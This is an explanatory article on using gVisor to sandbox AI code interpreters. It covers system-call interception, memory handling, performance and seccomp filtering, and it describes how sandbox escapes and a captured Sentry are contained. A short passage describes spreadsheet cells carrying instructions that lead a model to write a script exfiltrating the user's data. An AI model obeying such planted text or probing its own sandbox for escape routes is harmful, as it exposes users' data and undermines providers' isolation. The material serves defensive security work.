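# gVisor as a sandbox for AI code interpreters

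## Why does an AI code interpreter need more than an ordinary container?

gVisor is an open-source program that isolates untrusted software from the machine it runs on. It does the work of an operating-system kernel while running as an ordinary process, so that the software inside it makes its requests to gVisor and hardly touches the Linux kernel underneath. Google released it in 2018. AI companies now use it to contain their code interpreters, the features of AI assistants that run code the model has written, usually Python, on the provider's servers.

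In a typical job, a user uploads a spreadsheet of sales figures and asks which region grew fastest. The model writes a short Python script that loads the file, groups the rows and draws a chart. A server runs the script and returns the output to the model, which writes the answer. Nobody reads the script before it runs. Since the job lasts a few seconds and would leave a dedicated server mostly idle, the machine runs other customers' scripts at the same time.

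Anyone with an account can ask the model to run a script word for word, so a hostile user can run any Python code they like. An honest user may also upload a hostile file that somebody else made. The file may exploit a bug in the library that reads spreadsheets, or a few of its cells may contain instructions to the model, which it may follow when it writes the script. The model's own code can also do damage without an attacker, for example by filling the disk, starting processes in an endless loop, or installing a package that no one has reviewed. *Google Cloud donates three AI projects to CNCF Sandbox* (MacAndrew, 2026) reports that Drew Bradstock, a Google vice-president responsible for its Kubernetes products, raised the risk of installing unreviewed packages. The provider cannot tell these cases apart from the outside, so the only safe assumption is that every script is malicious.

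The provider has to protect everything on the machine that does not belong to the job being run. Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox*, the manual for a service that runs customers' containers in gVisor or in small virtual machines, says that hostile code that got out could crash the kernel and bring down the whole machine, copy another customer's data from memory or disk, or reach the operator's other cloud services. The manual describes operators as especially exposed if they let users upload and run code, or if their AI agents write and execute code, often unsupervised. A code interpreter's provider does both. Security engineers call it an escape when sandboxed code gains control of, or data from, the host or another sandbox.

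### What a container shares

A kernel is the core of an operating system and the only program with direct control of the processor, memory, disks and network cards. All other programs run in a restricted mode of the processor. The Python script can add and sort numbers in its own memory, but to open the spreadsheet it must make a system call, which is a request to the kernel. The processor then switches to its privileged mode, and the kernel checks whether this process may read the file, fetches the data, copies it into the script's memory and returns control to the script. Programs also use system calls to start other programs, get more memory and send data over the network. Linux has more than 300 system calls, and a few of them, such as the device-control call ioctl, each give access to many more functions.

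The usual way to keep programs apart on one Linux machine is to put each in a container. The 2017 draft of the *Application Container Security Guide* from NIST, the US standards agency, describes containers as a way to give each application its own view of a single operating system. A container image holds the program and its libraries but no kernel, so all the containers on a machine share that machine's kernel, called the host kernel.

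Three features of the host kernel provide most of a container's isolation. Namespaces restrict what a process can see. In NIST's example, listing all processes from inside a container with a web server shows only the web server. Control groups, or cgroups, restrict how much of the machine's resources a process can use. On a host with 10 gigabytes of memory, an administrator might allot one gigabyte to each of nine containers, so that a runaway script in one can't use up the memory the others need. Seccomp restricts which system calls a process may make. Docker's default seccomp profile, which its documentation describes as "moderately protective", blocks around 44 calls and leaves more than 250 available.

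All of this separation depends on records in the host kernel's memory. A namespace is a set of these records, which the kernel consults each time a process makes a system call. If one of the permitted calls contains a bug, such as a failure to check a length, data from the caller can spill into neighbouring memory. A hostile script that finds the bug may be able to overwrite the records or run its own instructions in privileged mode. The namespaces would then no longer restrict it, and it could read the files and memory of every other container on the machine. The project's GitHub page, as quoted by ITOps Times, stated that "Containers are not a sandbox", and gVisor's introduction for security researchers describes code behind such mechanisms as "only one system call away from host compromise".

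The people quoted above have an alternative to offer, but the point does not depend on their word. CyBOK's *Operating Systems Virtualisation Security*, a chapter of an academic reference work, traces it to a principle of the computer security pioneers Saltzer and Schroeder that any mechanism shared by two security domains may become a channel for leaking data. A shared kernel is a very large mechanism of this kind. As early as 2017, *NIST Guidance on Application Container Security* (Chandramouli, Souppaya and Scarfone) told operators that the host must guard against escapes, above all to protect containers from one another.

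In September 2020, researchers disclosed a flaw in the Linux kernel's code for raw network packets (CVE-2020-14386). A process with permission to open raw sockets could use it to corrupt kernel memory and gain administrator privileges. Brewer (2020) reported that the flaw did not affect users of the Google Cloud products that run on gVisor. Brewer, a Google vice-president, chose this one incident to illustrate a Google product, but the flaw is exactly the kind of bug the argument above concerns.

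Restricting a container's default seccomp profile to the system calls a script needs works well for a program that never changes. The gVisor documentation calls such rule-based filtering an excellent way to sandbox an application at native speed, if the remaining surface is small enough. But someone has to write the list of permitted calls in advance. Lacasse (2018), in *Open-sourcing gVisor, a sandboxed container runtime*, Google's announcement of the project, pointed out that operators often do not know which calls an application will make, and that a filter gives little help when the flaw lies in a call the application requires. A code interpreter is close to the worst case for this method because the program does not exist until the user asks a question, and it may then load a numerical library, start a subprocess, compile something or unpack an archive. A list broad enough for all of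 that leaves most of the kernel exposed.

### A second kernel

The established remedy is a virtual machine. A program called a hypervisor simulates hardware, on which a second complete operating system boots with its own kernel. The script makes its system calls to this guest kernel. If it compromises the guest kernel, it controls only that virtual machine, which holds no other user's data, and it must still defeat the hypervisor to reach the host. However, the host must set aside memory for each virtual machine and boot a full kernel in it. Containers often run inside virtual machines already, and a server rented from a cloud company usually is one, but this does not isolate users whose containers share the same virtual machine. Those containers also share its kernel, which is the host kernel in this threat model.

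gVisor is a third design. It keeps the second kernel and drops the simulated computer. Its developers have written a new kernel that offers programs the Linux system calls and that runs, from the host's point of view, as one more unprivileged process. The script opens its spreadsheet with the usual call, gVisor catches the call before the host kernel can act on it, and gVisor's own code works out the answer. That code makes some calls to the host along the way, but from a much shorter list, and it never simply passes the script's call through.

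Four names recur in everything written about the system:

- The Sentry is the kernel itself, a program in the language Go that answers the system calls of the sandboxed software.
- The Gofer is a separate process, with slightly more privilege, that gives the Sentry access to files on the host.
- The platform is the component that catches system calls and switches to the Sentry.
- runsc, short for "run Sandboxed Container", is the program that Docker or Kubernetes calls to start a sandbox, in place of the standard runtime, runc.

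Because runsc follows the common standard for container runtimes, a provider can keep its existing images and tools. Lacasse said that once runsc is installed, switching to it in Docker takes a single extra flag.

Linux is mostly written in C, where a programming mistake can let a program write past the end of a buffer or use memory it has already released. Many kernel exploits rely on bugs of this kind. The Sentry is written in Go, which checks array bounds at run time and manages memory automatically. This prevents most of these bugs but makes the code somewhat slower. The gVisor developers conclude that an attacker would have to exploit both the Sentry and the host kernel, which share no code, to break out. That is a fair description of the design, but it assumes that everything between the two, including the provider's configuration, is sound. An attacker who compromised only the Sentry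 would still have access to whatever files and connections the provider had granted to that sandbox. System calls also take longer than on plain Linux, and programs that need kernel features the Sentry lacks do not work.

The spreadsheet job carries risks beyond attacks on the host kernel, and gVisor's documentation describes the limits of its protection. If a hostile file takes over the Python process, the attacker gains access to everything inside that sandbox, and gVisor's kernel design does not prevent this. Text in a cell might also lead the model to write a script that sends the user's figures to an outside address. Such a script makes only legitimate system calls, so stopping it requires restricting the sandbox's network access. The developers also advise operators to give each customer a separate sandbox, because gVisor puts no boundary between users who share one.

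Services that a sandboxed script can reach need their own protection. In its manual, Google Cloud warns that databases, APIs and storage drivers sit outside the sandbox, and that an attacker may try to escape by exploiting one of them. It singles out storage drivers, which can have privileged access to the host. It also tells operators to set resource limits on every sandboxed container, since a script can disrupt other containers without an exploit by using up all the memory.

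Some attacks also make no suspicious system calls. In a Spectre-type side-channel attack, a program measures tiny differences in timing to infer what other software on the same processor has been doing. gVisor intervenes only at system calls and page faults (the interruptions that occur when a program touches memory the kernel has not yet mapped for it). Otherwise the code runs directly on the processor, as it would in a virtual machine, so the hardware or host kernel has to provide the defence. On its own service, Google uses core scheduling, a Linux feature that controls which programs may share a processor core at the same time. gVisor also cannot help if a flaw in the software that launches containers makes it start one without gVisor.

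### From Google project to foundation project

Google used containers heavily, and its engineers had created some of their basic components, including cgroups. Brewer writes that the company saw a need to strengthen the security of the technology that ran its internal systems. It released gVisor on 2 May 2018 at KubeCon in Copenhagen. The Sentry then supported about 200 system calls, enough for programs such as MySQL, Redis and Node.js. gVisor worked with Docker and, experimentally, with Kubernetes, the system that most large operators use to distribute containers over many machines. Google's *gVisor one year later* (2019) announced full Kubernetes integration.

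In the original case for gVisor, Lacasse wrote of a growing wish to run "more heterogenous and less trusted workloads", which in 2018 meant mostly code from a cloud company's customers. AI played no part in that case, but Google's *Sandboxing Untrusted AI Agents at Scale* (2026) makes much the same argument for agents, describing a shared host kernel as an unacceptable risk on machines with several tenants. gVisor's home page is now titled *The Sandbox Kernel for Agents*.

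In autumn 2026 Google donated gVisor to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), a subsidiary of the Linux Foundation that also looks after Kubernetes. According to *gVisor is being donated to CNCF* (Perot and Chen, 2026), Google applied on 7 September and the foundation accepted the application on 28 September. The post made the donation public on 2 October. Google Cloud published its own announcement on 5 November, *Open infrastructure for autonomous agents comes to CNCF* (Bradstock, 2026), which presented gVisor together with two younger Google projects for running and training agents.

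gVisor enters at the foundation's first stage, which happens to be called Sandbox. CNCF (2026) defines that stage as one for experimental projects "not yet widely tested in production". The description fits gVisor badly, given that Google told MacAndrew it runs millions of gVisor sandboxes a day in its own cloud. A provider should read the label as a statement about where the project stands in the foundation's process and draw no conclusion from it about the maturity of the code.

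Until the transfer, Google owned the name and the trademarks, and a failure in its internal test system could block an outsider's change. Perot and Chen, writing for gVisor's contributors at Google, announced that this block would end within weeks and that maintainers from other companies would get the right to merge code. Ant Group, Modal and Tines have committed people to that role. The larger step, planned to take some months more, is to move the source code out of Google's GitHub account and have organisations vote on governance decisions, so that Google can no longer settle them alone. Google says it will keep developing gVisor.

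Perot and Chen give difficulty with adoption as one reason for giving up control of gVisor, even though it was in wide use. Auditors and regulators often treat virtualisation as a proxy for security, and gVisor does not meet that test, although its developers claim a security record equal to that of virtual machines. Few cloud companies apart from Google sell computing time inside gVisor, even though many of their customers install it themselves. Perot and Chen suspect that these companies did not want to depend on a competitor's project. Their explanation is plausible, but they reached it by ruling out others and cite no statement from any of the companies.

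The other difficulty is that Google, Ant Group and Modal run gVisor on Linux kernels with private modifications that make it considerably faster. Google offered such changes to the Linux kernel's maintainers, who rejected them, according to Perot and Chen, because gVisor belonged wholly to one company. The donation is meant to remove that objection, but it is not yet known whether the maintainers will accept the patches. Until they do, a provider that installs gVisor on standard Linux should not expect the performance those three companies get, particularly for work that reads and writes a lot of data.

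## How does gVisor intercept a system call and answer it?

gVisor has had three platforms for catching a script's system calls and switching to the Sentry. They differ greatly in speed, but the course of a call is broadly the same on all of them.

### One call from start to finish

A script may ask for the number of its own process, for example to give a temporary file a unique name. In Python this is os.getpid(). Python passes the request to the C library, which places the number of the system call in a processor register and executes a special instruction, named syscall on x86 processors. On ordinary Linux the processor would now jump into the host kernel, which would do the work. In gVisor the call takes a different course:

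1. The platform catches the call before the host kernel can carry it out.
2. The platform hands control to the Sentry. For each thread of the script the Sentry runs a loop, which starts the script's code through a function named Switch. Switch returns only when something stops that code, and its return value shows that the cause was a system call.
3. The Sentry takes the number of the call from the thread's registers and finds the matching handler in its own table.
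4. The handler for getpid reads the process number from the Sentry's list of processes in this sandbox.
5. The Sentry puts that number where the script expects a result and calls Switch again. The script resumes at its next instruction.

The getpid example comes from gVisor's introduction for security researchers, and the behaviour of Switch comes from pkg.go.dev's package reference, *platform* (2025). The process number has meaning only inside the sandbox. The Sentry holds the rest of a kernel's state in the same way. pkg.go.dev's *Package kernel* lists open-file tables, signal handlers, clocks, namespaces and a lock manager, all of them Go data structures in the Sentry's memory.

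Between system calls, the script's instructions run directly on the processor at full speed. Once a piece of memory is available to the script, reading and writing it takes no longer than on plain Linux. gVisor's *Performance Guide* describes a loop that computes prime numbers and ran no slower under gVisor. Grouping a million rows of sales figures is similar work if the figures are already in memory. gVisor slows a script down when the script makes a system call or touches new memory for the first time.

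### Which calls need the host

System calls differ in how much work they cause behind the Sentry. *Running gVisor in Production at Scale in Ant* (Tan and He, 2021) describes four routes a call can take. Tan and He are engineers at Ant Group, a payments company that had deployed more than 100,000 gVisor instances by then.

The fastest requests are answered inside the script's own process. Linux gives every process a small library, the vDSO, that can answer a few frequent requests, such as reading the clock, without entering the kernel. The Sentry supplies its own version, and these requests are nearly as fast as on Linux. This version covers only part of what the Linux one does, and Ant's engineers extended it after noticing calls that it should have answered but didn't.

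The Sentry handles most system calls itself, without passing them to the host. Suppose a Python script starts a second program and reads its output through a pipe. The pipe is a buffer in the Sentry's memory. The Sentry copies bytes into it when the second program writes and out of it when the script reads, so the host doesn't create a pipe or handle the write.

A system call that has to wait can lead to a call to the host. If the script reads before any data has arrived, its thread has to sleep. The loop that serves the thread is a goroutine, Go's lightweight form of a thread, and the Go runtime distributes goroutines over a smaller number of host threads. When the runtime has no other goroutine to run, it puts a host thread to sleep with futex, the Linux call for waiting on a lock. The same thing can happen when two Python threads compete for a lock. The Sentry's lock manager handles the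 script's futex call, and the Go runtime may then make its own futex call to the host. The runtime, not the script, chooses the arguments of that second call.

On the third route, the request involves a host resource, such as data in an open file, and the Sentry makes a host call to fetch it. On the slowest route, the Sentry also exchanges messages with the Gofer, mainly to open files and perform similar operations. A separate filter restricts which host calls the Sentry can make on any of these routes.

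### Systrap

Systrap, the default platform, needs no virtualisation hardware and works on most Linux machines. *Releasing Systrap* (Bogomolov, 2023) introduced it as the replacement for ptrace on virtual machines, where most cloud customers run their software.

Systrap uses a seccomp filter that traps every system call the script makes, whereas Docker's seccomp filter blocks only certain calls. The host kernel sends the thread a signal, SIGSYS, instead of carrying out the trapped call. The signal interrupts the thread and makes it run a handler function that gVisor has prepared.

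The script's code runs in what gVisor calls a stub thread, in a child process of the Sentry. According to gVisor's *The systrap platform*, gVisor prepares the thread by installing the seccomp filter, setting aside a stack for signal handling in memory that the Sentry can also read and write, and registering a handler for SIGSYS and five other signals that report faults. Linux does not let a process remove a seccomp filter once it is installed, so hostile code in the stub cannot stop its system calls from being trapped.

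When the script executes the syscall instruction, the processor enters the host kernel, which runs the filter and prepares the signal instead of carrying out the call. As with any signal, the kernel first saves the thread's registers on the handler's stack. That stack is in shared memory, so the Sentry can read the saved registers without going through the host kernel. The handler notifies the Sentry, also through shared memory, and waits. The Sentry handles the call and can change the saved registers directly, for instance to insert the result. When the handler finishes, the kernel restores the registers and the script continues.

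Running the filter and building the signal frame still take time, but systrap can avoid both. On x86, a program typically makes a system call with a 5-byte instruction that loads the call number, followed immediately by the 2-byte syscall instruction. One form of jump instruction fits exactly into those 7 bytes. When the handler recognises the pattern, the Sentry can overwrite both instructions with a jump to gVisor code inside the same process, which does the handler's job without a signal. Overwriting them erases the call number, so gVisor encodes it in the jump's target.

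The next time the script reaches that spot, it goes straight to gVisor's code. Since a C library makes a given kind of call from only a few places, most of a busy program's calls can soon take this faster route. The rewriting only saves time. Security does not depend on it, because calls from code that gVisor has not rewritten, including code that the script generates while running, still go through the filter. ARM processors had no equivalent when Bogomolov wrote. Because the method alters a program's code in memory, gVisor has an option to disable it.

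### KVM

KVM is the part of Linux that lets a program use the processor's virtualisation hardware. The hardware gives a virtual machine its own set of privilege levels. On x86 these levels are called rings, with ring 0 for a kernel and ring 3 for ordinary programs.

gVisor uses these rings without booting a guest Linux. The Sentry itself occupies the guest's ring 0, and the script runs in the guest's ring 3. There are no simulated devices either, which saves the time for initialising them, according to gVisor's *Platform portability* (2020).

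A system call then works much as it does on a normal operating system. When a program executes `syscall`, the processor jumps to an address held in a register. Pratt (2018) explained to a user in *How gvisor trap to syscall handler in kvm platform ?* that gVisor sets this register in the guest to its own entry point, so the processor jumps directly into the Sentry. For a call such as `getpid`, it can jump straight back without involving the host kernel.

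A system call is harder to handle when the Sentry needs the host to answer it. The Sentry is an ordinary Go program that relies on a Linux kernel beneath it, and there is none inside the guest. gVisor therefore lets the Sentry run either as the guest's kernel or as a normal process on the host. The Sentry arranges the guest's memory so that every address refers to the same data in both modes, which lets it stop in one and continue in the other from the same instruction.

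Andrei Vagin, a gVisor developer at Google, described the mechanism in a message to the Linux kernel maintainers (LKML, *KVM/x86*, 2022). To enter the guest, the Sentry calls a function named bluepill, which executes a privileged instruction. The instruction has no effect in the guest but triggers a signal on the host, and the signal's handler starts the virtual processor with the thread's current state. When the Sentry tries to call the host kernel from the guest, the processor is forced to leave the virtual machine (a VM exit). The Sentry then resumes on the host and makes the call there. Further host calls go directly to the host kernel until the Sentry next has to run the script.

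VM exits are slow. On a Xeon Gold 6268CL, Vagin measured 3,600 nanoseconds for a host call that the Sentry makes from inside the guest. The call took 2,100 nanoseconds when a separate part of gVisor on the host made it instead. A kernel feature that Vagin was proposing would have cut the time to 1,000 nanoseconds by letting the guest have KVM execute the host call directly. These figures cover only the Sentry's own calls to the host, and the script's system call takes additional time.

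*KVM/x86* (Vagin, 2022), the proposal's cover letter, stated that Google and Ant Group already had code for the same purpose in their private kernels. The objections in the public discussion of this proposal were technical, although Perot and Chen attributed the rejection of Google's kernel changes to gVisor having a single owner. *Direct host system calls from KVM* (Corbet, 2022) reported that Thomas Gleixner, one of the maintainers, refused to expose system calls to driver code in this way, and that Paolo Bonzini, who maintains KVM, disliked a design that works only if guest and host share a memory layout. Almost no software except gVisor meets that condition. Moving gVisor to a foundation does not remove either objection, though maintainers may find it easier to accept a specialised feature that serves several companies.

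### Ptrace

The oldest platform used ptrace, the Linux interface for debuggers. A debugger can ask the kernel to halt another process at every system call and skip the call. The Sentry acted as the debugger. It created a child process for each address space, let the script run there, and took over whenever the kernel halted the process.

The method was the default because it worked on nearly any Linux machine. But each call required the host kernel to halt the script's process, wake the Sentry, and later switch back. gVisor's *package ptrace* describes the platform as useful mainly for development and testing, but anyone without access to virtualisation hardware had to use it in production.

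Systrap replaced ptrace as the default platform in mid-2023. The ptrace platform is still in the source code, but it is unsupported and the developers expect to delete it. Systrap still uses the ptrace interface to start its stub threads. Readers are most likely to encounter the ptrace platform in old benchmarks, including most of the charts in gVisor's Performance Guide. In *Unable to reproduce gVisor Performance Guide fio results* (Junior and Koopmans, 2026), a user could not match the guide's disk results, and Koopmans replied for gVisor that the guide was about six years old and predated systrap.

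### Memory and page faults

To load a large spreadsheet, Python requests memory with the system call mmap. pkg.go.dev's *mm* (2026), the documentation of the Sentry's memory manager, describes each stage of such a request. The Sentry answers the call by recording that a range of addresses now belongs to the script, but it does not yet provide any memory. Linux also waits to provide memory, because programs often ask for more than they use.

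When the script first writes to one of the new addresses, the processor finds no memory there and raises a page fault. Under systrap the fault arrives as a signal, just as a system call does, and under KVM it goes to the Sentry in the guest's ring 0. Only the host kernel controls physical memory, so the Sentry uses a temporary file on the host as its pool of memory. It reserves part of that file and calls mmap on the host to map the script's address to that part.

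The script then retries the failed instruction, which faults again. The host kernel now has a mapping for that address, so it supplies physical memory without involving the Sentry, and the instruction succeeds. The first use of new memory can therefore take two faults and a host call, where Linux needs one fault. The Sentry reduces the number of these double faults by mapping much more than the single page the script touched. Afterwards, the script can use the memory normally.

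If a script maps a file privately, it reads from a shared copy that the Sentry marks read-only. A write causes a fault, and the Sentry then copies the page to another part of its memory file and maps the script's address to the new copy. Linux also copies pages this way, but it can check the processor's page tables to find which memory a program is using. The Sentry has no access to the host's page tables, so it must keep its own list of every mapping it has made. It uses the list to determine which memory to release when the script finishes with it.

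Programs that allocate and free memory repeatedly incur this overhead each time. When Tan and He profiled a sandbox running a stress-testing tool, such operations made up a rather large part of the samples. A stress test exaggerates the effect. A data-analysis script behaves somewhat like the stress test if it creates a new temporary table at every step, but not if it loads its data once and keeps it.

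### Threads and signals

Each thread of the script has its own goroutine in the Sentry. The goroutine repeatedly starts the script's code, waits for it to stop, and handles the cause. According to gVisor's notes on the kernel package, the Sentry has no scheduler of its own for these threads and relies on the Go runtime to schedule them.

Go's scheduler assigns goroutines to host threads, and the host kernel's scheduler then assigns those threads to processor cores. Tan and He found that gVisor by default let Go use as many parallel threads as the host had cores, so a sandbox with a small share of a large machine woke and stopped host threads for no benefit. Ant set the limit to suit sandboxes of 4, 8 or 16 cores and saved processor time without slowing its applications. The finding dates from 2021, but a code interpreter's provider would recognise the situation of many small sandboxes running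 on a big server.

The Sentry also delivers signals inside the sandbox. For example, a script may schedule a signal for ten seconds later so that it can abandon a slow calculation. When the time is up, the Sentry saves the thread's state in the script's memory, as Linux would, and resumes the thread in the script's handler function. This requires all the thread's registers. An ordinary system call may require only the arguments, so a platform can leave the other registers where they are until the Sentry requests them.

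The host's signals and the script's signals are separate, even when they have the same name. The host kernel reports SIGSEGV to gVisor's handler in the stub both for a harmless page fault and for a read from an address the script never allocated. The Sentry then checks the address against its records. If the address belongs to the script, the Sentry provides the memory and the script continues. Otherwise, the Sentry delivers its own SIGSEGV to the script, and Python crashes as it would on Linux.

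A script that loops forever without making a system call would never return control by itself. The Sentry can still kill or pause it by interrupting Switch from outside, which stops the script's code wherever it is. The developers also divided the thread's loop into stages at which it can halt safely, so gVisor can save a whole sandbox to disk and resume it later. The break looks like a stray signal to the script.

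### What one call costs

The getpid call is the usual test for the cost of interception because the work behind it is almost nil. Tan and He published these figures in December 2021, for an Intel Xeon E5-2650 v2:

| Set-up | Time per getpid call | Relative to plain Linux |
|---|---|---|
| Linux | 62 ns | 1 |
| Linux with KPTI | 236 ns | 3.8 |
| gVisor on KVM | 830 ns | 13 |
| gVisor on ptrace | 6,249 ns | 101 |

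KPTI, a defence against the Meltdown processor flaw, makes every entry into the kernel slower. On a processor that needs it, the fair comparison for KVM is 830 with 236, a factor of 3.5. The ptrace figure agrees with an earlier exchange, *Performance of gvisor* (Izi and Scannell, 2018), in which Scannell took a user's measurement to be 7 microseconds and put switching on KVM at hundreds of nanoseconds.

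The table has no number for systrap because Bogomolov presented the results of the 2023 getpid test as charts. Systrap was faster than ptrace when it used the signal alone, and faster still with the rewritten instructions. The test ran on a four-processor Google Cloud virtual machine (n2-standard-4), which differs from Ant's machine, so even exact values could not be compared directly with the 830 nanoseconds.

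On KVM, some of the time goes to changing the processor's page tables. This happens twice on each switch between the script and the Sentry, because the Sentry acts as both guest kernel and host process. The Sentry's use of Go adds more time. On a system call, Linux moves to a prepared stack and calls the handler, whereas the Sentry has to return from Switch into the thread's loop before it can call its handler. Tan and He consider this overhead inherent in the design and think it can be reduced somewhat but not eliminated.

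The effect on a job depends on how often it makes system calls. By Ant's figures, 10,000 calls add about 8 milliseconds on KVM and 62 milliseconds on ptrace, which hardly matters in a job of several seconds. At 200,000 calls per second, KVM would add about 15 percent of one core's time. Most of Ant's applications stayed below that rate, and its profiles showed 2 to 3 percent of samples in the switch. Tan and He reported a total overhead below 1 percent for 70 percent of their applications, and below 3 percent for a further 25 percent. Ant had tuned gVisor, the Go runtime and some of the applications to achieve these results, so a provider that installs standard gVisor may not get the same overhead. Ant's applications were also payment services, which make a different mix of calls than a Python script does.

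Bogomolov's other tests suggest how heavily different programs rely on system calls. Converting video makes few calls. Compiling a large C++ library makes very many, mostly for files, and the database Redis is limited by calls because of its network traffic. Training machine-learning models is in between, since it has to fetch data but spends most of its time on arithmetic. The spreadsheet job is probably similar to model training, except at the start, when Python opens many files to load its libraries.

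### Choosing a platform

gVisor's *Platform Guide* recommends KVM on bare-metal hosts, which are physical servers with no hypervisor beneath them. It recommends systrap on hosts that are virtual machines or lack virtualisation support.

The reason is nested virtualisation. If the host is already a virtual machine, a sandbox on KVM is a virtual machine inside another, and the outer hypervisor has to take part in switches that the hardware would otherwise handle alone. Vagin wrote that KVM becomes much slower when nested. Some clouds do not offer nested virtualisation, and Bogomolov named ARM processors as hardware that lacked it. Bogomolov also advised users running KVM inside virtual machines to change to systrap for better performance.

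Systrap is therefore the choice for a provider that rents ordinary cloud servers, and it needs no configuration. KVM makes sense for a company that owns its machines or rents bare-metal ones, particularly if its jobs make many system calls. *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent* (Tan, Liu and Chen, 2026) lists the freedom to use ordinary servers among the reasons why Tencent, the Chinese internet company, chose gVisor for training AI agents, and gives lower cost as the advantage.

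An administrator can change the platform with one setting, and the script should run the same except for its speed. The platforms differ in security, however. Systrap exposes the host kernel's code for seccomp and signals to the sandboxed program, while KVM exposes the code that runs virtual machines, so a flaw in the code one platform exposes would not necessarily affect sandboxes that use the other.

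## How much of the host kernel can sandboxed code still reach?

To take over a host through its kernel, a hostile script in gVisor normally needs a flaw in the Sentry that lets it run its own instructions there, and then a separate flaw in host kernel code that it can reach through the few system calls the Sentry may make. gVisor's *Security Model* sets out this reasoning and compares it to that of a virtual machine.

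Sandboxed code can reach a little host kernel code from the start, because the host kernel handles the script's page faults and, under systrap, the signals that its trapped system calls cause. gVisor's developers cite a flaw called POPSS, which an attacker could exploit by running processor instructions, without any particular system call. gVisor relies on the host's defences against such flaws, as it does for side channels.

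### Taking over the Sentry

The Sentry's own attack surface is mainly the system calls it handles, which numbered 237 in November 2019. The developers write each one from scratch, so a bug in the Linux version is unlikely to recur, and they leave out specialised interfaces that ordinary container software doesn't need.

In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) examined what a script finds inside gVisor and four other sandbox products at their default settings. Under gVisor, the device directory had 15 entries, compared with 268 in a product built on ordinary containers. The Sentry does not implement io_uring, a Linux interface for fast input and output with a long history of serious flaws, and rejected the call. gVisor did reveal the host's total memory and the manufacturer's product name, which identifies the cloud company on a rented server.

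Go's memory safety protects this layer only where the code follows Go's rules. Kernel code sometimes has to break them, for instance to work directly with a sandboxed program's memory. The developers confine such code to files whose names end in "unsafe.go" so reviewers can find it. They also forbid C code in the Sentry and restrict which outside libraries its core may use.

Go's memory safety does not prevent logic errors, such as forgetting to check whether a process may open a file. Several of gVisor's published flaws are of this kind. Go also allows data races, in which two threads change the same data at once, and these can occasionally corrupt memory. The developers therefore test the Sentry continuously with automatically generated system calls, looking for races as well as ordinary bugs.

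### What a captured Sentry can do

The rest of the design assumes that somebody will eventually take over the Sentry. Voznika (2020), in *Containing a Real Vulnerability*, listed the restrictions that gVisor puts on its process:

- It runs in a cgroup and in namespaces, as a container does, but the namespaces are empty.
- Its root directory is read-only and contains only /proc, the directory in which Linux presents information about processes.
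- It runs as the user "nobody", with none of the capabilities into which Linux divides an administrator's powers.
- A seccomp filter restricts which host calls it can make, and with which arguments.

In the strict mode, with directfs off, the filter prevents the Sentry from opening host files. When the script opens its spreadsheet, the Sentry sends a request to the Gofer, which opens the file and may return a descriptor, a numbered handle through which the Sentry can read that one file. An attacker who took over the Sentry would have the descriptors the Sentry already held, but would have to request any other file from the Gofer, which serves only that container's files. The Gofer also has a seccomp filter, described in gVisor's *package filter* (2025), in case an attacker takes it over too.

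The Sentry also holds resources an attacker could use. Voznika named log files, a control channel, the KVM device on hosts that use that platform, and a socket that sends raw packets to the network. An attacker could use this socket to forge entire packets, whereas a script normally controls only their contents. Voznika conceded that the socket exposed more of the host kernel than the developers would like.

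Measurements from May 2026 match only part of Voznika's 2020 list of restrictions. Andronchik and Lokhmakov ran gVisor under Docker and found the Sentry running as root on the host, with a reduced set of capabilities and no user namespace of its own. The seccomp filter was in place on all 30 of its threads. They also found that runsc discards any profile an operator supplies for AppArmor, another Linux access control system. Directfs, which did not exist in 2020, probably explains part of the difference, because a Sentry that opens host files itself needs permission to do so. With fewer of the listed restrictions in force, the sandbox depends more on the seccomp filter, so a provider should inspect a running Sentry before counting on the others.

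### The filter on host calls

The Sentry installs the filter on itself as it starts. *Optimizing seccomp usage in gVisor* (Perot, 2024) describes the process. gVisor first collects the settings that affect which host calls it will need, such as the platform and the type of networking, and uses them to build a table of permitted calls, each with conditions on its arguments. It then translates the table into a program of at most 4,096 instructions and loads it into the host kernel, which runs the program whenever the Sentry makes a call. According to gVisor's developers, the host kills the sandbox if the Sentry makes a forbidden call.

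The filter can check only a system call's number and up to six numeric arguments. It can therefore allow one operation of a call and forbid another, but if an argument is the address of a data structure, the filter cannot read the structure's contents.

These checks take time because one call from the script can cause several host calls. In a test that compiled a C++ library, Perot replaced the filter with one that approved everything, and the total time fell by about 3.6 percent. That was roughly 15 percent of the time gVisor added. Perot then made the real filter faster and shrank it to less than a quarter of its original size without changing what it permits.

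In November 2019, gVisor's filter allowed 53 of the roughly 350 system calls in Linux 5.3.11, or 68 with networking enabled. *Blending Containers and Virtual Machines* (Anjali, Caraza-Harter and Swift, 2020) gives the same figures and specifies that the 15 extra calls are for host networking, in which the sandbox uses the host's network code. In May 2026, Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that a running Sentry was allowed 84 calls on a Linux 6.8 host. gVisor's default platform and much else had changed by then, so no single cause explains the increase. Over the same period, the filter for Firecracker, Amazon's microVM software, grew from 36 calls to 55.

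The Sentry normally uses only some of the host system calls it is allowed to make. When Andronchik and Lokhmakov had Python load the data libraries pandas and NumPy a hundred times, the Sentry made about 1.3 million host calls but used only 41 different system calls. An attacker who controlled the Sentry could also use the other 43 allowed calls, within the limits on their arguments.

The number of calls is only a rough guide to exposure, because some calls lead to a few hundred lines of kernel code and others to entire subsystems. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* says system-call filtering "isn't a sandbox" but a tool for people who build one. As Andronchik and Lokhmakov point out, a small surface limits which code an attacker can reach, but not how many bugs that code contains. Firecracker had the shortest list of permitted calls they measured,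 yet it had two flaws in 2026 that crossed the boundary to the host.

### A Linux flaw that gVisor did not share

According to Brewer, an employee of the security company Palo Alto Networks found CVE-2020-14386, the raw-packet flaw of September 2020, while auditing kernel version 5.7.

A Linux program can receive raw packets through a ring buffer, which is memory it shares with the kernel. It can also ask the kernel to leave free space before each packet. If the program asked for a very large space, the kernel miscalculated where to put the packet and could write up to ten bytes outside the buffer, which was enough for an escape. The program needed the CAP_NET_RAW capability, which Docker grants by default because tools such as ping use it.

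The same attack fails in gVisor for several reasons:

1. gVisor disables raw sockets unless the operator enables them with a separate setting, even if the container has the capability.
2. With raw sockets enabled, the script would still not find the vulnerable function, because gVisor's network code does not include this kind of ring buffer.
3. If gVisor did include it and repeated the mistake, Go's bounds checks would probably stop the write.
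4. If the write succeeded anyway, the attacker would control the Sentry and would still have to attack the host from there.

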